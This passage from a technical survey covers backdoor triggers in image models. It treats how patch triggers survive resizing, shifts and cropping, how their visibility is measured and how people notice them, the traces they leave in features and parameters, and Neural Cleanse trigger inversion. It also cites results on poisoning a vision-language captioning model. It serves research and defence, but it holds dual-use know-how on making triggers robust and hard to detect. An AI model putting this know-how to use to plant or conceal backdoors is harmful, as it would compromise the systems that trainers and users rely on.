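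Shrinking an image can turn an opaque patch into a faint one. Suppose a photograph shrinks from 224 to 32 pixels, and each new pixel is the average of a block of 7 by 7 old ones. If a 3 by 3 patch lies inside one block, it supplies 9 of the 49 values. Over a uniform background of value x, the new pixel is

x' = (40/49)x + (9/49)p

This is the mask equation for a single pixel with an opacity of about 0.18. If the patch contains both black and white pixels, p becomes their average, a shade of grey, so the pattern also loses its contrast.

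Some programs shrink an image by keeping one pixel from each block and dropping the rest. The patch is then either reduced to one fully opaque pixel or lost, depending on where it lies. If it were placed at random inside the block, it would remain in 9 cases out of 49, or 18%.

Enlarging an image harms a trigger much less than shrinking it. When an image is enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels, the patch becomes a square of about 21 by 21 pixels with slightly blurred edges and still covers the same share of the image. The effect of resizing therefore depends on whether the attacker adds the patch before or after it. An attacker who posts altered photographs online has to add the patch before and does not choose how the trainer will resize them.

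The shape of the mask affects how much of the trigger survives resizing. For example, averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels shrinks an image to a quarter of its width. If 16 opaque trigger pixels form a square that lines up with a block, they become one fully opaque pixel. If they are scattered far apart, they become 16 pixels with an opacity of 1/16 each. Over a uniform background, the two triggers have the same l0, l1, l2 and l∞ norms before resizing, but afterwards the l2 norm of the square is four times that of the scattered pixels.

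There is less direct evidence on shape than on size. Abad and colleagues used only square patches and suggest that future work test shape.

### What a convolutional network shares across positions

A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so a filter that responds to a red square in the top left corner also responds to one in the middle. This suggests that a backdoor might work wherever the patch appears.

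But later layers may treat each position differently. In many networks, including the driving network, the filters' outputs go into fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each position. Such a layer can connect "gas" to a strong response in the top left corner and give no weight to the same response elsewhere.

Other networks keep some information about a patch's position even though they take the average or maximum of each filter's output over the whole image. This information comes from the edges, because a network usually surrounds the image with zeros to compute outputs at the border. A 3 by 3 filter centred on a corner pixel covers four real pixels and five of these zeros, a combination that never occurs in the middle of the image. Training can therefore produce a filter that responds to a patch next to the border but not to the same patch elsewhere.

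*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) showed that a network with a single convolutional layer could classify perfectly where in the image a patch was, even though it kept only each filter's highest output. In deeper networks, each output depends on a large area that often extends beyond the image, so the border can affect outputs far from it.

### Tiles in a vision transformer

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square tiles. With tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, a common size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 tiles. The network converts each tile into a list of numbers, each a weighted sum of the tile's pixels, and normally adds information about the tile's position. Later layers combine the lists from different tiles.

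All tiles share the same weights, but each pixel position within a tile has its own. If a patch moves by exactly 16 pixels, it lands at the same position in the next tile and adds the same amounts to that tile's sums. If it moves by 3 pixels, its pixels are multiplied by different weights and the list of sums changes. A small shift could therefore change the network's response more than a large one.

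A patch can also fall across the edge of a tile. For a 3 by 3 patch at a random position, this happens about 23% of the time, and the network then receives the trigger in two or four pieces. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels is too large for one tile and always overlaps between four and nine tiles.

Raj and Arora tried to remove their trigger by blacking out random tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. With 10% of the tiles blacked out, the wrong-label attack still succeeded 79% of the time, the same as without the defence. Blacking out half the tiles lowered the success rate to 63%, but it also lowered the detector's mean average precision on clean images from 64.9 to 43.9. Random erasing removes many useful parts of the image for each trigger it hits.

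### Planting the patch in different places

Abad and colleagues compared patches placed in the four corners and the middle of the image, using the same position in training and testing. No position was best in every case.

On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, squares worked about equally well in all four corners, but those below 8% of the width mostly failed in the middle. At 8%, position made little difference. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, squares worked in the middle and mostly failed in the corners, although a large green square in a corner reached up to 40%.

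For the digits, the black background explains much of the effect of the square's position. In the corners, a white square has full contrast and a black square has none. In the middle, the square covers part of the digit and competes with the strokes that identify it.

The TinyImageNet result is harder to explain. Abad and colleagues suggest that objects in TinyImageNet are centred less often than those in the other two datasets, which is plausible but untested. Other published attacks place the patch according to which regions of the image a model relies on most.

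Position mattered much less in a test on an image-captioning model. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, attacked BLIP-2, which describes pictures in words and whose image part is a vision transformer. The backdoor makes the model insert a phrase chosen by the attacker into the caption. Lyu combined four patch sizes with six placements, one of which was a new random position in each image. The success rate is the share of triggered images whose caption contained the phrase:

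| Position | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 | 25 × 25 | 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Upper right | 98.3% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Bottom left | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Bottom right | 98.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Centre | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Random | 97.2% | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

Every combination worked at least 97% of the time. Larger patches failed slightly less often, averaging 0.1% for the largest size and 1.5% for the smallest. But in a separate test of size alone, a 10-by-10-pixel patch worked 99.7% of the time and a 15-by-15 patch only 96.8%, so differences of one or two points may be variation between training runs.

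Lyu's attacker is a strong one, who controls the training, uses loss functions designed for the attack, and makes poisoned copies of the 3,000 clean training examples. The patches were also fairly large. On an image 224 pixels wide, they would take up 7% to 13% of the width, and Abad and colleagues found that position mattered less for larger squares. The grid therefore shows that an attacker with this much control can plant a trigger of this size almost anywhere, but not that a weaker attacker could do the same with a patch of a few pixels.

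### Moving the patch after training

The captioning scores on clean images differ between cells of Lyu's grid, so each cell seems to come from a separately trained model. The grid therefore cannot show what happens when the patch is in one place during training and another during testing. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*.

A trigger can be described by its location and its appearance. The location is the position of the bottom right pixel of the smallest box that contains the trigger, and the appearance is the colours and arrangement of the pixels inside that box. In one experiment, a black and grey square of 3 by 3 pixels was planted in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 images, and either its location or its appearance was changed at test time.

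Moving the square by only 2 or 3 pixels reduced the success rate from 100% to below 50%. Poisoned images made up 25% of the training set, so a shortage of them does not explain the drop. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) uses the same two characteristics and also finds that attacks are sensitive to both.

Making the grey pixels darker at test time sharply reduced the attack's success rate, but making them lighter did not. This agrees with the opacity results, where a trigger more opaque at test time than in training generally worked at least as well. Random noise over the whole image had no effect on the attack with this kind of patch. At the highest noise level, a ResNet-34 classified only 36% of clean images correctly but still responded to the trigger every time.

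The sensitivity to location probably comes from how Li and colleagues prepared the images. They randomly cropped the training images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, but added the patch only after cropping, so it was always in exactly the same place, right against the border. The network could therefore learn to respond to the pattern only in that corner, because nothing in the training data distinguished this rule from responding to the pattern anywhere.

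### Flips, crops and random transformations

If a small shift can break a backdoor, a defender can try to shift every image before giving it to the model. Li and colleagues tested two simple ways of doing this that require no knowledge of the trigger. One mirrors the image from left to right. The other shrinks it by a few pixels, places it at a random position inside a frame of the original size and fills the rest with black.

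They then modified the attack by applying random flips, shrinking and padding to the poisoned training images. These are the success rates on ResNet-34, where "fixed" means that the trigger never moved in training and "varied" means that it did:

| Trigger | In training | No defence | Mirrored | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque 3 × 3 patch | Fixed | 100% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
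| Same patch at opacity 0.2 | Fixed | 100% | 0.8% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Symmetrical, clean-label | Fixed | 98.7% | 98.8% | 24.2% | 4.8% |
| Opaque 3 × 3 patch | Varied | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same patch at opacity 0.2 | Varied | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Symmetrical, clean-label | Varied | 96.4% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 98.7% |

Mirroring an image moves a patch from the bottom right corner to the bottom left, which disables a backdoor that relies on a fixed patch position. It does not disable the clean-label trigger of Turner and colleagues, because that trigger looks the same when mirrored.

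The figures for shrinking are roughly what we would expect if the patch has to stay in its corner to work. After shrinking by 2 pixels, the corner of the image can be 0, 1 or 2 pixels from the corner of the frame in each direction. If all positions are equally likely, the patch stays in place in one case out of nine, or 11%. After shrinking by 4 pixels, this falls to one in 25, or 4%. Shrinking also blurs the patch a little, which may account for some of the effect.

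The defence lowers accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 94.1% to 93.6% with mirroring and to 91.4% with shrinking by 4 pixels. But the second half of the table shows that an attacker who controls training can easily overcome it by moving the patch around during training, so that only its appearance predicts the label.

The success rate still fell sharply when Li and colleagues shrank the test images by more than the attacker had allowed for. Varying the trigger weakened the clean-label attack somewhat when there was no defence, and on a second network, VGG-19, its success rate dropped from 95.6% to 86.0%. That attack poisoned only a quarter of one class, and a trigger that appears in many positions takes more examples to learn.

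The random padding could itself have become a trigger, since it adds black edges to the poisoned images. To rule this out, Li and colleagues applied the same transformations to the clean training images when they measured the success of the varied attacks.

They also printed images with the trigger and photographed them from near and far. The model trained with a moving patch gave the target label for all the photographs they show, while the model trained with a fixed patch gave it for none. There were only a few photographs, but the result fits Gu and colleagues' test with a real Post-it note, because the stickers in Gu and colleagues' training images also varied in size and position.

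An attacker who only contributes images must add the patch before the trainer crops them, so the usual CIFAR-10 procedure can move the patch or cut it off. The trainer adds a border of 4 pixels on each side and cuts out a random 32 by 32 square, which gives nine possible offsets in each direction. For a 3 by 3 patch in a corner, five of the offsets in each direction keep the patch's full extent in that direction, two keep part of it, and two remove the patch. Across both directions, the patch remains complete in 25 of 81 cases (31%), loses some of its pixels in 24 (30%), and disappears in 32 (40%).

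Routine cropping therefore removes the trigger from many poisoned images, leaving the model with a wrong label and no trigger to associate with it, but in the rest it shifts the patch's position, much like the transformations that made Li and colleagues' attack robust. Backdoors planted through contributed images may thus depend less on an exact position than Li and colleagues' main experiment suggests, but may need more poisoned images.

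Lyu's results and those of Li and colleagues are consistent. Lyu's random placement worked at least 97% of the time because the patch had also moved during training, while the fixed patch had always been in the same place and so failed after a small shift. That shift of 2 or 3 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image is the same fraction of the width as 14 to 21 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide.

### Triggers that fit only one image

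In all these attacks, one trigger works on many images. Nguyen and Tran instead defined an attack in which each image has its own. Both the mask and the pattern become functions of the clean image:

x' = (1 − m(x)) ⊙ x + m(x) ⊙ p(x)

Here the mask includes the opacity. In principle, the trigger can have a different shape and position in every image, but the generator network produces only the pattern and combines it with a mask set in advance.

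Nguyen and Tran require that a trigger made for one image fail on every other image. Giving each image a different trigger does not ensure this, because the network might learn a feature that all the triggers share and respond to any of them on any image. Someone who found a single triggered image could then copy its trigger onto other images and reproduce the attack, as with an ordinary patch.

Training uses three kinds of image to make each trigger work only on the image it was generated for. About 10% carry their own trigger and the target label. Another 10% carry a trigger made for a different image and keep their correct label. The remaining 80% are clean. The presence of a trigger alone doesn't determine the label, so the network has to learn whether the trigger belongs to the image beneath it. A separate loss term pushes the generator to produce different patterns for different images,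 because otherwise it tends to produce the same pattern for all of them.

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Success with the image's own trigger | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 99.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| German traffic signs | 99.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% |

The separation was good but incomplete. On CIFAR-10, adding the wrong trigger reduced accuracy by 6.5 points, so some mismatched patterns still caused errors. The attack also worked on test images that neither network was trained on, so the classifier learned a general relation between image and pattern instead of memorising pairs.

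Defences that look for one trigger shared by all images did not detect this backdoor. However, the attack needs a much more demanding setup, because the attacker has to train the classifier and the generator together, as in LIRA. A sticker printed in advance also cannot adapt to what the camera records around it.

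## Measuring how visible a trigger is

How noticeable a trigger is depends on who is looking and what they can examine. A reviewer of training data might compare a poisoned image with the original but more often sees only the poisoned one, and an auditor may have only the trained model. Because the l-norms and PSNR don't measure what people notice, researchers also use formulas meant to imitate human vision, tests with volunteers, and measurements of the model itself, though the results often disagree.

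### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two images one small region at a time. For each region it computes

SSIM = [(2μμ' + C₁) / (μ² + μ'² + C₁)] × [(2κ + C₂) / (σ² + σ'² + C₂)]

Here μ and μ' are the average pixel values of the region in the clean and the triggered image, σ² and σ'² are the variances, and κ is the covariance, which is high when the two regions get lighter and darker in the same places. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure. Identical regions score 1. The constants C₁ and C₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1, prevent division by zero.

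The score for the whole image is an average over the regions. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), for example, splits each image into blocks and averages their scores. This averaging hides small patches. Take the white 3 by 3 patch on a 32 by 32 image with the value 0.4 everywhere, and use blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. If the patch lies inside one block, that block scores only 0.02, because a flat grey area has gained a sharp white square. The other 15 blocks score 1, so the image scores 0.94. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same patch affects one block in 784 and the score is 0.999. (Many programs use overlapping regions, which changes the figures somewhat.)

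An SSIM score of 0.999 can mean a barely perceptible change across the whole image or an obvious one in a corner. *Backdoor Attacks against Hybrid Classical-Quantum Neural Networks* (2024) reports an Imagenette example in which a BadNets patch and a slight colour shift both scored above 0.999, although the paper describes the colour shift as more natural-looking.

SSIM also falls only slightly when brightness changes evenly across an image. Blending white over the whole grey image at an opacity of 0.094 gives the same l2 size as the small opaque patch, but an SSIM of 0.99.

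### Distance in a trained network's features

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced a measure called LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. ("Patch" here means a cropped piece of an image and has nothing to do with triggers.) They were dissatisfied with pixel measures and SSIM because these often contradict human judgement. Blurring, for instance, changes an image's appearance a great deal but its l2 distance only a little. LPIPS takes four steps:

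1. Feed both images to a network that has learned to classify photographs.
2. Record the outputs of several layers and rescale them to a common size.
3. At each position in each layer, square the differences between the two sets of outputs and add them up, giving some channels more weight than others.
4. Average over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

LPIPS is 0 for identical images and higher for images that look less alike. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements on image pieces of 64 by 64 pixels. For most of these, people saw an original and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. The network's features matched people's choices better than SSIM or PSNR did.

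Step 4 dilutes a small patch much as SSIM does. If a layer has 56 by 56 positions and the patch affects 25 of them, those 25 get less than 1% of the weight in the layer's average. The dilution is weaker in deep layers, where each output depends on a larger area of the image. A person who spots a white square in the corner doesn't average it with the rest of the picture. The distortions in the human tests were noise, blur, colour shifts, warps, compression and the typical errors of image-generating networks. None was a small pasted mark, so the tests give no direct evidence that LPIPS suits patches.

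### A patch and a blend compared

Tajalli and colleagues applied ten measures of image change to ten attacks on four datasets, as part of their October 2026 benchmark. These are six of the results for the BadNets patch and the whole-image blend on CIFAR-10:

| Measure | Patch | Blend | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13.2 | 230 | Patch |
| l2 | 2.84 | 4.92 | Patch |
| l∞ | 0.811 | 0.191 | Blend |
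| PSNR | 25.8 dB | 21.0 dB | Patch |
| SSIM | 0.956 | 0.784 | Patch |
| LPIPS | 0.004 | 0.048 | Patch |

Measured by l1, the blend is 17 times as large as the patch, but measured by l∞, the patch is four times as large as the blend. The blend changes the image's 3,072 values by about 0.075 on average and none by more than about 0.2, whereas the patch leaves almost all of them unchanged and changes a few by as much as 0.8. The blend could therefore seem the subtler trigger in a paper that reported only l∞, and the patch could seem subtler in one that reported only SSIM.

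The larger trigger was not the more effective one. These are the attack success rates on ResNet18 with 5% and 0.3% of all training images poisoned:

| Dataset | Patch, 5% | Patch, 0.3% | Blend, 5% | Blend, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 88.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 100% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 84.2% |
| Imagenette | 100% | 86.7% | 98.9% | 73.5% |

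At 5% the patch and the blend are nearly equal, but at 0.3% the patch is ahead on every dataset, by 5 to 13 percentage points. Trigger strength therefore depends on more than l2 size, by which the blend should have done better. According to the theory of trigger direction, a trigger works best in directions where clean images vary least, which may explain the patch's lead. The broad light and dark areas of a blended picture resemble the natural variation between photographs more than a sharp pattern in a fixed corner does.

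### Scores for training images and test images

Three of the ten attacks in the benchmark use a fainter trigger in the training images than at test time, as Chen and colleagues did with glasses, so each has two sets of scores. On CIFAR-10 these were:

| Attack | l2, training | l2, test | SSIM, training | SSIM, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Patch | 2.06 | 6.77 | 0.972 | 0.956 |
| Adap-Blend | 2.63 | 4.97 | 0.903 | 0.783 |
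| Narcissus | 3.43 | 9.98 | 0.818 | 0.532 |

A trigger can be less visible in the training set than at test time, so visibility scores can be compared only if it's clear which images each one describes. Adap-Blend changes a test image almost exactly as much as the ordinary blend does, but its changes to training images are about half as large. Narcissus makes its pattern three times as strong at test time, raising the largest change to a pixel value from 0.063 to 0.188. The training score matters to people who review the dataset, and the test score matters to people who monitor the images given to the finished model.

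### What people notice

Few studies have asked people to look for triggers, and most of these appear in papers that propose one of the triggers being tested. Nguyen and Tran ran a study whose design several later papers followed. They took 25 photographs of German traffic signs and made a triggered copy of each. Forty people first learned how the attack worked and what to look for, then classified the 50 images as genuine or altered, which gave 2,000 answers per type of trigger.

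Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, repeated the test with 40 people and added a trigger that reduces the number of colours. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both tests:

| Trigger | Triggered images missed, 2021 | Clean images flagged, 2021 | Triggered images missed, 2022 | Clean images flagged, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| Whole-image blend | 1.4% | 10.1% | 2.3% | 7.2% |
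| Warp | 38.6% | 17.4% | 42.0% | 21.8% |
| Fewer colours | – | – | 50.7% | 48.1% |

People spotted more than 90% of the patches and nearly all the blends. Warps were much harder to spot. In the 2021 test, participants flagged 61% of the warped images and only 17% of the clean ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. Some noticed that a round sign was not quite round. With the reduced colours, they flagged about half of the altered images and about half of the clean ones, as they would by guessing.

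Interpreting such a test requires both error rates, because a person who calls every image clean misses every trigger. Doan and colleagues report that people missed 60.8% of LIRA's triggered images and flagged 40% of the clean ones. The participants therefore called about 60% of each kind clean, so they were guessing with a slight preference for "clean". The same paper's figures for patches, blends and warps are identical to Nguyen and Tran's, so they are evidently not from a third independent test.

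*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study, and it came from a group that was not promoting its own trigger. The researchers implemented ten backdoor attacks and ten adversarial-example attacks on six datasets. They collected 30,369 answers on 1,526 questionnaires, mostly from computer science students at three institutions. One group of participants saw each altered image next to its original, another saw three clean images from the same dataset for reference, and a third had no reference.

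| What participants could compare with | Patch triggers flagged | Warps flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 92.7% | 28.5% | 5.2% |
| Other clean images | 89.0% | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Nothing | About 90% | 32.6% | 23.7% |

Patches were the easiest attack to spot in all three settings. When people couldn't see the original, they flagged warped images only 5 to 9 percentage points more often than clean ones. Seeing the original made the most difference for an Instagram-style colour filter. People flagged 98.6% of filtered images shown next to the original and between 33% and 39% of those shown without it. The filter changes the picture a great deal, but the result still looks like an ordinary photograph.

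Small patches were also harder to notice on large photographs, and noise was harder to notice on busy images than on plain backgrounds. The participants saw small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, at four times their original width, so a patch of 4 by 4 pixels appeared as 16 by 16. They might have missed more triggers at the original size.

These rates probably overstate how well a reviewer would do with a real dataset. In the side-by-side test, nine pairs in ten contained an altered image, whereas perhaps one image in 300 is altered in a training set. Participants with clean reference images took a median of 66 seconds to check 20 images. At that pace, checking 50,000 images would take about 46 hours. If 150 of them carried a patch, a reviewer with the same error rates would find about 134 but also flag about 6,200 clean images. Sorting the flagged images might still expose the attack,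 since the poisoned ones would all share the same mark.

Several smaller tests give mixed support to claims of invisibility:

- *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) asked 20 people to pick the poisoned image out of five, 200 times per dataset. They did no better than guessing, even though they knew the typical signs of a trigger.
- *Megatron* (2024), an attack on vision transformers, showed volunteers a clean and a poisoned image side by side. For about half the pairs, fewer than 48% chose correctly. That is close to guessing, but it leaves open how many people recognised the other half.
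- *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) reports that its trigger fooled people 49.5% of the time and an older one 4.9%. It concedes that slight colour changes can still give the new trigger away.
- *Sneaky Spikes* (2023), which uses recordings from event cameras instead of photographs, found in a test with 25 people that a trigger's visibility depended on its location and colour, in line with SSIM.

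### How well the formulas predict what people see

Liu and colleagues also computed 24 measures for every attack and compared them with the detection rates. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the attacks in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. PSNR and SSIM should correlate negatively with detection, because higher values mean more similar images.

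| What participants could compare with | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | −0.82 | −0.77 | 0.78 |
| Other clean images | −0.59 | −0.58 | 0.64 |
| Nothing | −0.48 | −0.50 | 0.59 |

All these formulas need the original image, so it makes sense that they best predict what people see when those people have the original too. They are less accurate for most reviewers, who don't have it. The correlations were strong only among attacks that spread noise over the whole image and weak among patches, so SSIM and LPIPS are least informative about the type of trigger that the mask equation describes best.

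LPIPS values do not transfer well between studies. In Tajalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the blend's LPIPS is 11 times the patch's. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, with averages over six datasets of 0.007 for a blend and 0.034 for a patch. Differences in opacity, patch size or image size could explain the reversal.

### Warps and reduced colours

The mask equation doesn't describe warping or colour reduction, but both show how inconspicuous a trigger can be. Nguyen and Tran make a warp by choosing small random shifts for a coarse grid of points and interpolating between them, which smoothly distorts the whole image. They use the same distortion as the trigger for every image. When 50 triggered images were displayed on a screen and photographed with a phone, the attack still worked on 96% of them, so the trigger doesn't depend on exact pixel values.

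Wang and colleagues round each colour value to one of 32 levels instead of 256. Rounding alone can leave visible bands in smooth areas such as the sky, so they also use dithering, a standard technique that passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. With 128 levels, the change was so small that the model had trouble learning it, and the success rate fell.

On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured an l2 size of 2.84 for the patch, 1.42 for the warp and 0.525 for the reduced colours. The warp and the patch have almost the same LPIPS scores, 0.0043 and 0.0044, but on traffic signs people missed about 40% of the warps and fewer than 10% of the patches.

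Both attacks require control of the training process, and the warp lowered clean accuracy enough that a customer could notice without looking at any image. On CIFAR-100, at a 5% poisoning rate, clean accuracy fell from 73.3% without a backdoor to 72.9% with the patch and 66.8% with the warp.

### Traces inside the model

Tajalli and colleagues mainly asked whether a trigger that barely changes the image also leaves little trace in the model. They looked for traces in feature space and parameter space.

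A model's features are the numbers it computes for an image just before the final layer. A backdoor is visible in these features if triggered images form their own cluster, and several methods for removing poisoned training images rely on this separation. The silhouette score measures the separation by comparing each image's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It is close to 1 for well-separated groups and around 0 for overlapping ones. A second measure, DSWD, measures how far apart the two groups lie along the directions that matter most for classification.

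In parameter space, the question is whether a few channels carry the backdoor. (A channel is the output of one filter.) Three measures address this:

- UCLC is an upper limit on how strongly a channel can amplify a change in its input. It needs only the model's weights.
- TAC is the change in a channel's output when the trigger is added to an image.
- TUP, which Tajalli and colleagues introduced, divides a channel's TAC by that of a clean model given the same trigger, then multiplies the result by the channel's UCLC. A high value means that the channel responds unusually strongly to the trigger and can also influence the answer.

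These are the results for four attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5% of all training images poisoned:

| Measure | Patch | Blend | Warp | Fewer colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.507 | 0.473 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| UCLC (clean model: 6.09) | 6.59 | 6.49 | 6.33 | 9.42 |
| TAC | 3.90 | 3.05 | 10.7 | 8.50 |
| TUP | 16.2 | 3.68 | 9.30 | 21.0 |

Reducing the colours changes the image less than a fifth as much as the patch does, measured by l2. It still separates the features just as clearly and changes the channels' outputs more than twice as much, probably because the model has to amplify a tiny input change more to produce a completely different answer. The blend changes the image more than the patch does by most image measures, but its TUP is less than a quarter of the patch's, perhaps because a change spread over the whole image can act through many channels at once.

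To compare all ten attacks, Tajalli and colleagues ranked the traces within each dataset and averaged the ranks, so that 0 is the smallest trace and 1 the largest:

| Attack | Trigger | Image | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Blended image | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Warp | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Fewer colours | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
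| Adap-Patch | Several patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Blended image | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Computed pattern | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Computed pattern | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Patch | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

No attack has the smallest trace in all three columns. BppAttack leaves the smallest trace in the image but one of the largest in the parameters. DFBA, which writes a patch backdoor directly into a trained model, hardly changes the image but concentrates the backdoor in one channel per layer, where it stands out. The two Adap attacks are designed to leave a small trace in the features, and Grond is designed to leave a small trace in the parameters. Each largely succeeds.

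The claim that a trigger with low visibility in one space often has high visibility in another combines two findings, which are not equally well supported. The first is that measures from different spaces are not interchangeable. Across all 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, the average rank correlation was 0.66 between two image measures, −0.11 between an image measure and a feature measure, and −0.24 between an image measure and a parameter measure. On average, agreement was 0.50 higher between measures from the same space than between measures from different spaces (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.62).

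The second is a real trade-off, in which shrinking the trace in the image enlarges the trace in the model. The evidence for this is weaker, because the interval for the correlation of −0.24 runs from −0.41 to 0.07, which includes zero, and because DFST leaves a large trace in both the image and the features. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* also reports a mismatch between measures of visual similarity and its own measure of how well a backdoor blends into the model.

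Some of the model measures are unstable. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four of the attacks with different random seeds, UCLC and TAC typically varied by about 17%, so the UCLC gap between the patch and the blend is not meaningful. The feature measures and TUP varied by 7% or less.

### Small traces and failed backdoors

A model may show little trace of a backdoor because it never learned one. BppAttack on Imagenette is a clear case:

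| Share of all training images poisoned | Attack success rate | DSWD | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73.6% | 1.34 | 59.2 |
| 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.040 | 0.394 |

At the lower rate, the attack appears extremely well hidden by both measures, but the model has learned almost no backdoor. The same problem affects the comparison between network types. Tajalli and colleagues repeated most of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, an older convolutional network, and ViT-Small, a vision transformer. The ranking of feature traces on VGG16 was similar to that on ResNet18, but quite different on ViT-Small. The success rate on ViT-Small was 22% for the warp and 3% for the reduced colours, compared with 100% for the patch and 99% for the blend, so the small traces of the first two are weak evidence of how well they hide. The parameter measures apply to convolutional channels, so ViT-Small has no results for them.

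To check whether failed attacks had distorted the main result, Tajalli and colleagues removed the 15 combinations with a success rate below 60%. BppAttack still had the smallest trace in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. With a threshold of 80%, the same three attacks had the smallest traces, but Adap-Patch and Grond had only one combination left each, so the team trained each one 14 more times. Every Grond run and all but two of the Adap-Patch runs reached at least 80%, and by most of the measures the two attacks still left smaller traces than the patch, blend, warp and colour attacks.

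The trade-off between success and concealment is stronger inside the model than in the image. BppAttack and DFBA left the smallest traces in the image and still had success rates close to 100%. An Adap-Patch model had the smallest trace in the features, but its attack worked on only 41.6% of triggered images. Two Grond models had the smallest traces in the parameters, with success rates of 76.6% and 92.9%.

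## Recovering the mask from a trained model

Tajalli and colleagues could measure most of the traces inside their models only because they already had the triggers. A defender who receives a finished model has no trigger to test, but can try to reconstruct one by trigger inversion.

The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, by Wang, Yao and colleagues. It requires the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean images, but not the training set or any triggered images. If a patch of 4 by 4 pixels makes the model classify any image as "bird", the smallest mask that does this has a sum of at most 16. The other classes have no such patch, so a mask for one of them has to cover enough of each image to override its content. If one class has an unusually small mask, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

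### Searching by gradient descent

With the opacity merged into the mask, the mask equation is

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

The defender can use any clean images for x and has to find m and p. For each class t, Neural Cleanse searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(t, f(x')) + λ × |m|

Here f is the model, and the loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the clean images. The sum of the mask values is |m|, and λ sets how heavily a large mask counts against a solution. The search has five steps:

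1. Choose a class t and a starting mask and pattern.
2. Apply them to a batch of clean images and run the model on the results.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each value of m and p on the total. The model's weights stay fixed.
4. Move every value of m and p a small step in the direction that lowers the total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the total stops falling, adjusting λ along the way so that the model assigns more than 99% of the images to class t.

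The defender then records the sum of the mask and starts again with the next class.

Step 3 works because the mask values can be any number between 0 and 1, so they can change in small steps. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.4, the pattern is white there and the mask value is 0.2. The blended pixel is then 0.52. Raising the mask value to 0.21 brightens it to 0.526 and adds 0.01 × λ to the penalty. If the brighter pixel lowers the loss by more than that, the mask value rises, and otherwise it falls. Only pixels that contribute enough to the wrong answer keep a high mask value. To keep each mask value in range, the program adjusts an unrestricted number w and converts it with tanh(w)/2 + 0.5, a formula Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give in their account of the method.

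Because of the adjustment in step 5, the search usually finds a working trigger for every class, even in a clean model. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports that in adapted versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the recovered triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time in both clean and backdoored models. A recovered trigger's success rate is therefore not evidence of a backdoor, and the test depends entirely on the size of the mask.

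### Deciding which mask is too small

Neural Cleanse compares the masks with one another, so the defender doesn't need a clean model for reference. It measures their spread by the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance of the values from their own median. Each class then gets an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |mask sum − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

For normally distributed values, multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its anomaly index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. An unusually large mask only means that it is hard to make the model assign other inputs to that class.

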